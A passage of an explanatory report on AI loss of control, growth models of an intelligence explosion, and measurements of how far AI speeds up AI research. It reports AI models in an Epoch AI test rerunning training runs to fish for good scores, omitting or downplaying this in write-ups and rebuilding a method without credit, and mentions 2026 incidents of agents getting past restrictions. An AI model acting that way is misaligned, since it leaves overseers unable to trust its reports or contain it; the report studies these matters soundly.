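The claim that control is a contest is doubtful as a general rule. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that more resources or continued operation could help a system achieve many different goals, but that this does not mean every capable AI must seek power or resist intervention. Developers might train systems that accept correction. Aguirre's point about perfectly aligned systems still holds, but it describes a milder loss of control, because people who cannot follow an adviser's reasoning can still dismiss the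 adviser as long as they have someone else to turn to.

By contrast, Nielsen (2025) thinks in *ASI existential risk* that the danger lies in the power superintelligence would confer and in easier access to dangerous technologies, whether or not a system escapes control. If he is right, some people would remain in charge of development and might use that power terribly. This danger and loss of control could arise at different stages, since an AI company may gain power while its systems still need direction and lose it once they don't.

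### Limits on what intelligence can achieve

Aguirre also assumes that a large advantage in intelligence would win the contest. Luuk (2026) objects in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* that an intelligent system still needs permission or access to act, as well as knowledge, which it often has to get from slow experiments.

In Luuk's model, a researcher tests hypotheses one at a time, and only a fraction r of them are productive. The researcher's intelligence, β, is the probability of picking the best hypothesis available. Otherwise the researcher picks at random, so the chance that a test is productive is β + (1 − β)r. If r is 0.1, a researcher with β = 0.9 succeeds in 91% of tests and one with β = 0.1 succeeds in 19%. The more intelligent researcher therefore advances about 4.8 times as fast. That advantage grows as productive hypotheses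 become rarer, but it cannot exceed the ratio of the two β values, which is 9 here.

Greater intelligence doesn't make any single test quicker. In Luuk's simulations, even a researcher who always chose the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time to finish when experiments were physical and slow, compared with 9.4 when they were digital. In the digital setting, compulsory authorisation steps cut the advantage of the researcher with β = 0.9 over the one with β = 0.1 from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold.

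Some of this follows from Luuk's assumptions. A superintelligence might invent faster tests, run thousands at once or learn more from each one, but the model excludes all three. Luuk also accepts that experimental limits are weaker in purely digital work, which is a serious concession here because AI research is mostly digital. AI research still has slow steps, such as training runs that can take three months or more. But experimental limits probably protect people's power over the physical world more than their control over AI research. An AI system that had taken over a company's research might still be unable to stop somebody from cutting the electricity.

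Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to have their large effects. New methods can appear quickly, but they have little effect until people and organisations rearrange their work, which happens slowly in safety-critical fields. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. They would keep people in control by restricting what AI systems are allowed to do and by auditing and monitoring them, without relying on each model to have the right aims. They expect supervising AI to become a growing share of human work.

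The 2026 incidents are a problem for this view, because the agents got past restrictions that people had set or thought they had set. But the incidents are evidence that companies contained their agents badly, not that containment is impossible. The UK institute, for example, no longer gives models internet access by default in its security tests.

A bigger problem is that slow adoption protects some parts of the economy much more than others. A hospital may take ten years to change how it treats patients, but an AI company can use a better model in its own research almost immediately. It has a strong commercial incentive to do so and usually doesn't need a regulator's approval. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the economy as a whole, they could be wrong about the few companies where superintelligence would be developed.

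### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that humans could lose control even if AI is adopted slowly and no AI system tries to seize power. They observe that states, companies and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. If AI gradually takes over these roles, that dependence weakens. Formal controls such as voting may weaken too, as AI shapes more of what people read and what governments do.

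Kulveit and colleagues think that if people lost influence in one area, they would lose it in others too. For example, companies that no longer need many workers can use their wealth to influence politics, and political decisions can speed up the replacement of workers. Anyone who refuses to use AI falls behind competitors who use it. In the end, people might be unable to recover their influence, even though nobody decided to give it up.

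The claim that institutions stop serving people they no longer need is probably the weakest part of the argument. Governments funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens' work, and many treat those citizens badly. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and still is. Strong institutions may therefore keep serving people if they are built before governments stop depending on their citizens' work. Pensioners in many countries also keep their votes and incomes long after they stop working.

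Replacement by AI need not be permanent. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, people who delegate decisions may keep the right to take them back, as well as alternatives to the AI systems they use. But they might not be able to exercise that right in practice. A company can stop using AI for a month and see what happens if it has kept its human experts, but probably not if it let them go ten years earlier.

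A government that wants to stop AI development may likewise keep the legal power to do so long after it can no longer bear the consequences, because its tax revenue, hospitals and ministries all depend on AI companies. Halting the training of new models while existing ones keep running would be much less disruptive than switching everything off. But the government would still need people who could judge when to halt training, and advisers who did not depend on the companies' AI for their answers.

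## Mathematical models of a threshold in AI progress

Once AI systems do most AI research, progress might speed up for a while and then level off, or it might keep accelerating. How much time people would have to react to a loss of control depends on which happens. Economists and AI researchers have built growth models to work out the conditions for each outcome.

### Good's argument and the step it leaves out

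The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for an explosion in machine intelligence in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design an even better one, and Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

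Good's premises imply that each machine could build a better one, but not how much better or how quickly, so "unquestionably" is too strong. If every improvement is harder to find than the last, machines could go on improving forever while progress slowed almost to a halt. Similar feedback is common in other technologies. Better computer chips power better tools for designing chips, as Chan, Winter and colleagues point out. Yet in industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026).

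Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a simple example. Suppose an AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of its software. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows down because the work required for each doubling triples while the workforce only doubles.

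If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and any number of them would fit within eight months. Ideas still get harder to find, but progress accelerates because the workforce doubles each time while the work needed for the next doubling grows by less than a factor of two.

### The standard model

Most recent models start from a theory that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain how research drives economic growth. For AI, its central equation is:

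dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, so when A doubles, developers need half as much compute to reach a given level of capability. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the speed at which A rises. The other symbols are:

- L, the amount of research labour;
- δ (delta), the productivity of each researcher, which scales the speed up or down but has no effect on the threshold;
- λ (lambda), which measures how much extra researchers help. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. At λ = 0.6 they make it only about 1.5 times as fast (2^0.6), because they duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate;
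- β (beta), which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed research staff, each doubling of A divides its percentage growth rate by 2^β. At β = 0.4, the growth rate falls by about 24% with each doubling.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δ × L^λ × A^(−β). While people do the research, this rate stays constant only if L^λ rises as fast as A^β, so that A grows in proportion to L^(λ/β). Each doubling of research labour then brings λ/β doublings of efficiency, and this ratio is r, the returns to research effort. Although r is defined in terms of cumulative effort, cumulative effort soon grows at the same rate as labour when labour grows at a steady rate. Researchers can therefore estimate r from past human research, if they assume that the same returns will apply to AI.

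Once AI does all the research, the amount of labour depends on the AI's own efficiency. If C is the compute that runs the AI researchers, then L = C × A, because a doubling of efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

The growth rate is now δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β). If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises with A, even if nobody adds compute or human labour. This is self-sustaining acceleration, and the condition λ > β is equivalent to r > 1. Growth is exponential if λ equals β, and the growth rate falls as A rises if λ is less than β.

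Some papers define r differently. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the Oxford researcher Toby Ord, uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. Ord's r and the ratio λ/β both equal 1 at the threshold but differ elsewhere. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, for example, λ/β is 1.5 and Ord's r is 1.2.

Ord notes that the model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent whenever that was more effective.

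### Two cases on either side of the threshold

In the fully automated model, each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months and λ is 0.6. If β is 0.4, each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the last, so the next two take 10.4 and 9.1 months. The total time for all the doublings converges to 12 / (1 − 2^(−0.2)), or about 93 months. If β is 0.8, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last, so progress gradually slows.

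| Gain in efficiency | β = 0.4 (r = 1.5) | β = 0.6 (r = 1) | β = 0.8 (r = 0.75) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32-fold | 46 months | 60 months | 81 months |
| About 1,000-fold | 70 months | 120 months | 242 months |
| About 1,000,000-fold | 87 months | 240 months | 1,210 months |
| Unlimited | 93 months | Never | Never |

The three cases start at the same speed and take a few years to diverge. The value of r determines whether growth accelerates, but not how sharply. If λ were 1 and r were still 1.5, the doubling times would shrink faster and their sum would converge to 58 months.

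Progress can also be very fast below the threshold. In another of Forethought's examples, r is only 0.7, but the first doubling takes one month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so AI software becomes about 30 times as good in about ten months. A short first doubling is plausible if companies can run millions of AI researchers as soon as they automate AI research. Forethought roughly estimates that software efficiency, which used to double every six months, would then double every month or two. That jump could happen whether or not progress kept accelerating afterwards.

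People can affect the timing by choosing C. If they halve the compute that runs the AI researchers at the start, and λ is 0.6, every doubling takes about 1.5 times as long, and the 93 months become about 141. A tenfold cut would extend them to about 369 months, or 31 years. Neither cut changes r, so in this model a one-time limit on compute delays the acceleration but doesn't prevent it.

Growth is exponential only if r is exactly 1, which would be a remarkable coincidence if nobody intervened. Forethought suggests that people might bring this about by putting up barriers when progress seems too fast and removing them when it seems too slow, as governments tightened and relaxed restrictions during the Covid pandemic. But this works only if people can still slow progress down.

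### Singular growth and generation time

With r = 1.5, the equation gives infinite efficiency after 93 months. This is called singular growth, and Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects it to happen literally. A model of singular growth can fit the data well for a long time and fail before the date when it predicts infinity. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, use the example of the human population, whose doublings since the year 0 took about 1,100, 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to past population estimates and calculated that the population would approach infinity on 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow within about a decade, and the world now has about eight billion people.

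Ord's main question is what it takes for a model to reach infinity at all. He replaces the right-hand side of the equation with a general function, so that dA/dt = f(A). If A starts at A₀, the time it takes to reach infinity is:

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to ∞

Each small increase in A takes a time equal to its size divided by f(A), the speed at that level, and the integral adds up these times. If the total is finite and f(A) stays positive along the way, growth is singular. Ord calls this the blow-up condition.

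In the standard model, any growth faster than exponential meets the condition, but Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the standard equation. If f(A) is A × log(A), growth is faster than exponential but the integral is infinite. Suppose A starts at 10 and its logarithm doubles every year. A is then 100 after one year, 10,000 after two, 100 million after three and 10^16 after four. Its percentage growth rate keeps rising, but A is finite at every date.

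Such an equation might apply if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the number of researchers grew. By itself this is a narrow special case, and Ord says any diminishing returns could easily rule it out. But growth that is faster than exponential without being singular becomes much more likely once the model includes the time each improvement takes.

The standard equation assumes that an improvement speeds up research the moment somebody finds it. In practice, developers have to train and test a new model before it can help build the next one. The time each cycle takes is the generation time, a term that Ord borrows from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. If the generation time never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of cycles can happen before any given date. Each cycle adds a finite amount to A, so A cannot reach infinity by that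 date, however large the improvements are.

Ord proves that growth in a step-by-step process is singular if and only if infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time and the improvements add up to an unlimited total. The improvements don't have to get bigger. Adding 1 to A in every round is enough if the rounds get shorter quickly enough.

The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described a process of this kind in 1985. Suppose AI systems take over the work of doubling computing speed, and the first doubling takes two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next takes six months, and so on. The total is 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 4 years. But the total can be infinite even if the generation time shrinks towards zero. If the rounds took 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year and so on, the first hundred would take about 5 years and the first million about 14, and the total would grow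 without limit.

It seems very unlikely that developers could shorten the generation time without limit. Ord gives examples of loops that take decades, such as inventing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips, and others that take months, such as designing a better way to train a model. Some take only seconds, such as an AI agent rewriting the software around it, but that leaves the model itself unchanged. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reports that most existing attempts at autonomous self-improvement level off rapidly.

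If Solomonoff's doublings could never take less than three months, the first four would take three years and nine months. After that, computing speed would double every three months, or 16-fold a year, until it reached some other limit. Ord thinks an intelligence explosion could plausibly follow this course. Exponential growth at human speed would give way to a period of acceleration, then to much faster exponential growth at machine speed, and finally to a plateau.

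People could also impose a minimum time between generations. If every new generation had to pass a six-week review before doing research, at most eight or nine could follow one another in a year. This would rule out singular growth, but not big jumps from one generation to the next, so reviewers would also have to monitor how much each generation improved. Ord mentions enforced pauses and monthly limits on capability gains as possible restrictions.

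Ord warns that ruling out singular growth does not make the process safe. If AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, a decade of progress would happen every year. During a three-month safety review, the field would advance as much as it now does in two and a half years. For keeping control, this speed matters more than whether the curve has a vertical asymptote.

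### Bottlenecks

The standard model treats λ and β as constants. Cunningham and colleagues drop this assumption and express the threshold in terms of elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. Self-sustaining acceleration requires that a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency raises dA/dt by more than 1%, with human labour and compute held fixed. Part of this effect is direct, because past discoveries make further ones easier or harder, and the rest comes from more capable AI doing research. In the standard model, these parts are 1 − β and λ, which sum to Ord's exponent.

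Each improvement in AI can speed up research by less than the one before if research also depends on something that AI cannot supply. Suppose people still have to do a tenth of the work, measured by the time it takes today, and AI does the rest instantly. Research then goes ten times as fast, and better AI cannot make it any faster. Cunningham and colleagues list human labour, data and compute as possible bottlenecks. Compute is needed to train models, run AI researchers and conduct experiments.

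Training compute could be especially important, because algorithmic progress so far has mostly helped large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is the level of algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 10, better algorithms raise capability until A reaches 10, but further improvements have no effect until compute increases. In this model, a cap on compute would eventually stop progress, whereas in the standard model a cap only slows progress. But developers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they were scaling up compute. If compute stopped growing, they might look for a different kind of algorithm.

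The number of researchers who can usefully work at once also limits progress. In the standard model with λ = 0.6, a million times as many researchers make progress about 4,000 times as fast, so they could do ten years of research in less than a day. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. He writes that no number of today's engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test some improvements before they can start on others. AI research also has sequential steps. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but they do not shorten the sequence of calculations within each one.

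Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how much research effort people or machines can use at once, which rises as tools for dividing and coordinating research improve. If this ceiling rises at least as fast as research effort, the standard result holds. If it rises more slowly than effort but faster than the technology as a whole, an explosion still occurs but takes longer. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

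Nobody knows how fast the ceiling would rise. Copies of an AI model can share code and experiment logs without years of training, so the switch from human to AI researchers could raise it a lot at once. But copies also tend to share biases. Trammell suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed time. He still expects automation to produce a technological explosion, but he objects to inferring its existence and timing from past growth rates alone.

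*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. This is reasonable, since a task stops being a bottleneck once it is automated. But it is uncertain how soon AI could take over the last few tasks. They may be the hardest to automate or speed up if they include judging which research directions are worthwhile or waiting for a long experiment to finish.

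### Growth spurts and narrow acceleration

AI will probably help more with some parts of AI development than with others. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this could produce temporary growth spurts. Suppose training a model involves two processes, each of which uses 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. A tenfold improvement cuts the total from 100 units to 55, which makes training about 1.8 times as efficient. Another tenfold improvement cuts it only to 50.5, a further gain of 9%. The total can't fall below 50 until AI improves the other process too.

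A spurt can also end because a process reaches a ceiling. If code already runs at half a chip's maximum speed, AI can at most double the code's efficiency. Progress may therefore rise above the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration during a spurt and then fall below it without anyone intervening, so the threshold is not necessarily an irreversible tipping point. Progress could also cross the threshold more than once if AI learns to improve one process after another.

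Acceleration could also be confined to certain abilities. The feedback loop needs only the narrow abilities that help improve algorithms, and these may mostly involve tasks whose results a computer can check easily, such as making code run faster. Broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy may depend on data that is harder to get, and improve much more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow acceleration is the more likely kind in the near term. It could bring breakthroughs in mathematics and computational chemistry while progress in messier fields stayed slow.

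Narrow acceleration alone would not produce superintelligence, which requires a large advantage at nearly all intellectual work. But broad abilities could catch up soon afterward. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system might remove the obstacle that had kept it narrow, for example by discovering algorithms that learn from far less data. People who judged the danger by AI's effect on jobs or economic output would see little cause for alarm until broad abilities caught up.

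### Economic feedback

In the models discussed so far, compute is fixed or changes only when people decide to change it. In a growing economy, better AI also earns money that pays for more chips and data, which make AI better still. This can happen within a single company whose revenue pays for its next data centre, long before AI noticeably affects national output. According to Cunningham and colleagues, this economic loop could in principle sustain an acceleration without automated algorithm research.

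Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish a software loop, a loop in which AI designs better chips, and a loop in which AI and robots build more chips. The strengths of these loops add up, so if r were 0.7 for software and 0.5 for chip design, neither loop would accelerate alone, but the two together would, with a combined r of 1.2. But the same obstacle can weaken several loops at once. For example, all three are weaker if greater intelligence does little to speed up research.

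Davidson, Halperin and colleagues combine technological and economic feedback loops in one model. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of research in other sectors made growth infinite within six years. Ord's point about generation time is a reason to doubt the infinite growth in this result, but not the rapid growth before it.

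Economic feedback gives governments more time to notice and intervene than software feedback does, because chip factories and data centres are large, take years to build and need permits and investors. A software loop could run inside one company on chips it already owns. But economic feedback also makes slowing down more costly, because a company that holds back its best products gives up the revenue that would have paid for its next chips.

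### Whether measurements could reveal an explosion

Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions about the shape of f(A), measurements over a finite period can neither confirm nor rule out that an explosion is under way. The blow-up condition depends on the whole curve, including levels of AI that nobody has reached. Growth can be slow at one level and faster at a later one, or the reverse. Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate that today's feedback is below the threshold but strengthening therefore covers only the current part of the curve and cannot show whether an explosion will happen.

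Rising growth rates do not prove that growth is singular either. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If this pattern continued, the measure would grow faster than exponentially but would not reach infinity in finite time.

Measurement error makes the problem worse near the threshold. In the standard model with λ = 0.6 and a first doubling of 12 months, the second takes about 11.8 months if r is 1.05 and 12.3 if r is 0.95. No existing measure of AI progress could reliably detect this two-week difference, yet growth accelerates without end on the first path and slows on the second. The paths still stay close together for years, with a thousandfold gain taking about 110 months on the first and 133 on the second. An r slightly above 1 therefore need not cause a sudden change, and misjudging which side of the threshold AI is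 on would have modest consequences at first.

The choice of scale also affects whether progress appears to accelerate. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo ratings. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, and the same programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. People can therefore disagree about whether AI progress is accelerating even if they agree on every test result. Singular growth would be visible on either scale, though, because if a quantity goes to infinity in finite time, so does its logarithm.

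Some measures can go to infinity without anything dramatic happening. If an AI system's error rate falls from 2% to 1% and then to zero, the average number of tasks between errors rises from 50 to 100 and then to infinity, but the system has only become perfectly reliable at those tasks. Ord sees a similar problem with METR's "time horizon", which tracks the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. The time horizon could become infinite while AI still lacked abilities that METR's tests do not cover.

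Ord still counts an elasticity above 1 as evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 as evidence against it. He also recommends looking at how the elasticity is changing and how far and how fast developers could shorten the generation time. He suggests that governments could require frontier developers to report their current generation times, especially for the main stages of training. These figures would give an idea of how many rounds of improvement could happen before anyone had time to respond, though they would not settle whether an explosion was coming.

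## Measurements of how far AI is speeding up AI research

Growth models depend on data that is mostly held by AI companies. The companies have published some of it, and outside researchers have tested how well AI does research by itself. The results are fairly clear evidence of faster progress, at least at Anthropic, but much weaker evidence about whether the acceleration could sustain itself.

### What the companies report

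In March 2026, AI did 1% of Anthropic's research and engineering work with people supervising it only at a high level. By August the share was 26%, Chan, Winter and colleagues report. Anthropic measured its own work, and the result depends on how research is divided into tasks. If AI takes over the easiest quarter of the tasks, researchers may still spend most of their week as they did before.

The share of work that AI does also doesn't translate directly into speed. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the other 74% at their old pace, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The real speed-up could be larger, because AI also helps people with the rest of their work, or smaller, because people have to check AI's work.

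Figures on code have the same weakness. Claude writes more than 80% of Anthropic's new code, and Cunningham and colleagues cite company data showing that each engineer added about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, argues that research may have sped up far less than eightfold, although others at METR disagree. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and every project needs a fixed amount of code, even instant coding only doubles the number of projects. Eight times as much code would then mean four times as much per project, and much of the extra code would probably have little value.

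OpenAI's September 2026 account of its research describes heavy use of AI under human direction. Two months earlier, the company had reported that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share cannot exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less. The figure also measures OpenAI's input to automated research rather than the resulting output.

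OpenAI has described one case in more detail, in which its model Sol carried out the post-training of a smaller model, Luna, in response to a brief prompt. Post-training refines a model after its initial training. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Sol chose the settings and the chips and ran the training script. This is useful work, but far from inventing a better training method. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, reports that AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, while people judge which ideas and results to pursue.

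### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR has made the most thorough outside measurement. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of the data it saw, which included training compute, the benchmark scores of internal models and forecasts for a future model.

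METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The public part of the case rests on a benchmark index. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic maintains its own version of the index. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

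Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offers two explanations for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

The estimate also depends on whether unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz notes that an earlier estimate of about 1.7 rose to 1.9 once METR added Anthropic's recent internal models. Someone who looked only at released models could argue that there was a single jump, with Mythos, and no lasting change in the rate of progress.

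*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR's best guess, which it calls substantially uncertain, is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. On a simple reading, Anthropic is progressing 1.9 times as fast as before, and without AI's help it would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast.

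Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details might help rival developers move faster, which is a legitimate concern, particularly for anyone who worries about races. But Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers have to rely on METR's statement that it found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. Even for people with full access, much of the redacted material had several plausible readings, according to METR.

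In August, Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had sped up its work significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document was less definite. In it, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless given the uncertainty, but a factor of two is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy.

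### Tests of AI as a researcher

Results from controlled tests are less impressive. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, the whole job of inventing a training method. For the test, Epoch AI chose a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours on an AI chip and no internet access, and had to find a new method that beat a strong existing one.

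Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared results after similar amounts of training time, Sol's share fell to 15%. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a good score. Sol's write-up left out these repeated runs, and Fable 5's barely mentioned them, although the model elsewhere described them as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". People would therefore have to check all such research carefully, which would use up some of the time that automation saves.

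Epoch then tried newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding SDPO without acknowledging it, but still fell short of the original result. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments, so implementing a known idea was evidently still difficult for the models.

The test covers only one invention, SDPO, and it is a rather demanding target because it is a published success and most human ideas fail too. A fairer comparison would give a group of human researchers the same assignment and the same 3,000 hours. Presumably, few of them would come up with anything as good as SDPO.

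AI does better on narrower tasks. Cunningham and colleagues cite results in which AI systems generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to optimise something, but had low success rates on complex debugging. Anthropic compared its models' research choices with those of human researchers. Its 2025 models made the better choice about half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. The increase is a sign of progress in judgement, which many people expect to be among the last human advantages.

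These results are consistent with METR's finding, because an assistant who cannot run a project alone can still double the output of someone who can. Although the tests are evidence against full automation in late 2026, METR's figure suggests a large speed-up without it.

### Trials with human developers

The best way to measure how much AI helps people is to randomly choose the tasks on which they may use it. METR did this in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well. They took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster.

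That result is now out of date. METR's *February 2026 progress report* describes newer data suggesting that AI had begun to speed developers up. But METR found that its trial had become unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. If they decline to take part, or don't submit the tasks on which AI would help them most, the trial underestimates the speedup.

Surveys avoid this problem but depend on people's impressions, which were badly wrong in 2025. Technical workers surveyed by METR in 2026 estimated their own productivity gain at 1.4 to 2 times, and Anthropic staff reported a gain of about four times from Mythos Preview. METR considered an earlier Anthropic staff survey weak evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. The rise in such estimates since 2025 probably reflects a real increase in productivity, but the size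 of the estimates is hard to trust.

### Estimates of r

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r, the returns to research effort, from historical data on three areas of AI research in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They used the number of people publishing in each area as a proxy for research labour.

Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, all above the threshold of 1. But the 90% credible intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only the third excludes values below 1.

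To project what would happen after full automation, Chan and colleagues average these estimates and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. So r is about 1.39, and each doubling of efficiency would take 76% as long as the one before. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the current pace. Progress would then be ten times as fast as today after eight or nine doublings, which would take about 17 months.

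The value of λ deserves more attention than it usually gets. At 1.40, twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, so adding researchers makes each of them more productive. That is hard to square with the expectation that large teams duplicate work and lose time to coordination. Applying the same method to other values gives the following times until progress is ten times as fast:

| Returns to research effort (r) | λ = 1.4 | λ = 0.6 |
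| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 | 27 months | 60 months |
| 1.39 | 17 months | 37 months |
| 1.9 | 11 months | 23 months |

With r below 1, progress would never reach that speed in this model.

The projection also requires r to stay constant while efficiency rises more than 350-fold. With λ = 0.6 and r = 1.39, r would have to stay constant while efficiency rises about a millionfold. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 because progress will reach physical limits, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

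Several other assumptions could change the answer in either direction. Developers rapidly increased compute during the years behind the estimates, so r may include gains that came from the added compute rather than from researchers. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would raise r. Chan and colleagues also assume that progress continues at its current pace on the day of full automation, but a sudden increase in research labour could make the first doubling much shorter.

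That increase could be very large. OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) a day. Models in one test produced about 500,000 tokens in an attempt at up to eight hours of research work. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, and Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction. This estimate assumes that AI with expert ability would cost no more to run than today's models. OpenAI would also have to stop serving its customers to use all its compute for research.

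### Whether experiments would run short of compute

Twenty million researchers would add little if most were waiting to run experiments. Epoch AI estimates that about 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, so experiments are already a major expense.

*Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses differences in the relative prices of labour and compute to estimate how well one can replace the other in AI research. If experiments don't have to grow along with the largest models, researchers can largely make up for a shortage of compute, and an intelligence explosion driven by software alone remains possible. If experiments must grow in proportion, the same data suggest that such an explosion is not possible.

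A hypothetical company has enough compute to run 100 useful experiments a month. Better algorithms double the efficiency of its chips, and it uses the gain to build a model equivalent to one trained with twice the compute. If useful experiments can stay the same size, the company can now run 200 a month. But if they must also double in size, it can still run only 100, however many AI researchers it has.

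Small experiments may reveal little about what works in very large models, but researchers can already make some predictions from very small models and may learn to make better ones. Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive, which seems fair. Whether experiments have to grow matters for control as well as for forecasting, because a limit on compute would slow AI research much more if they did.

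### The 15% threshold and the 9% estimate

Cunningham and colleagues use a three-step calculation to ask whether AI already contributes enough to research for self-sustaining acceleration.

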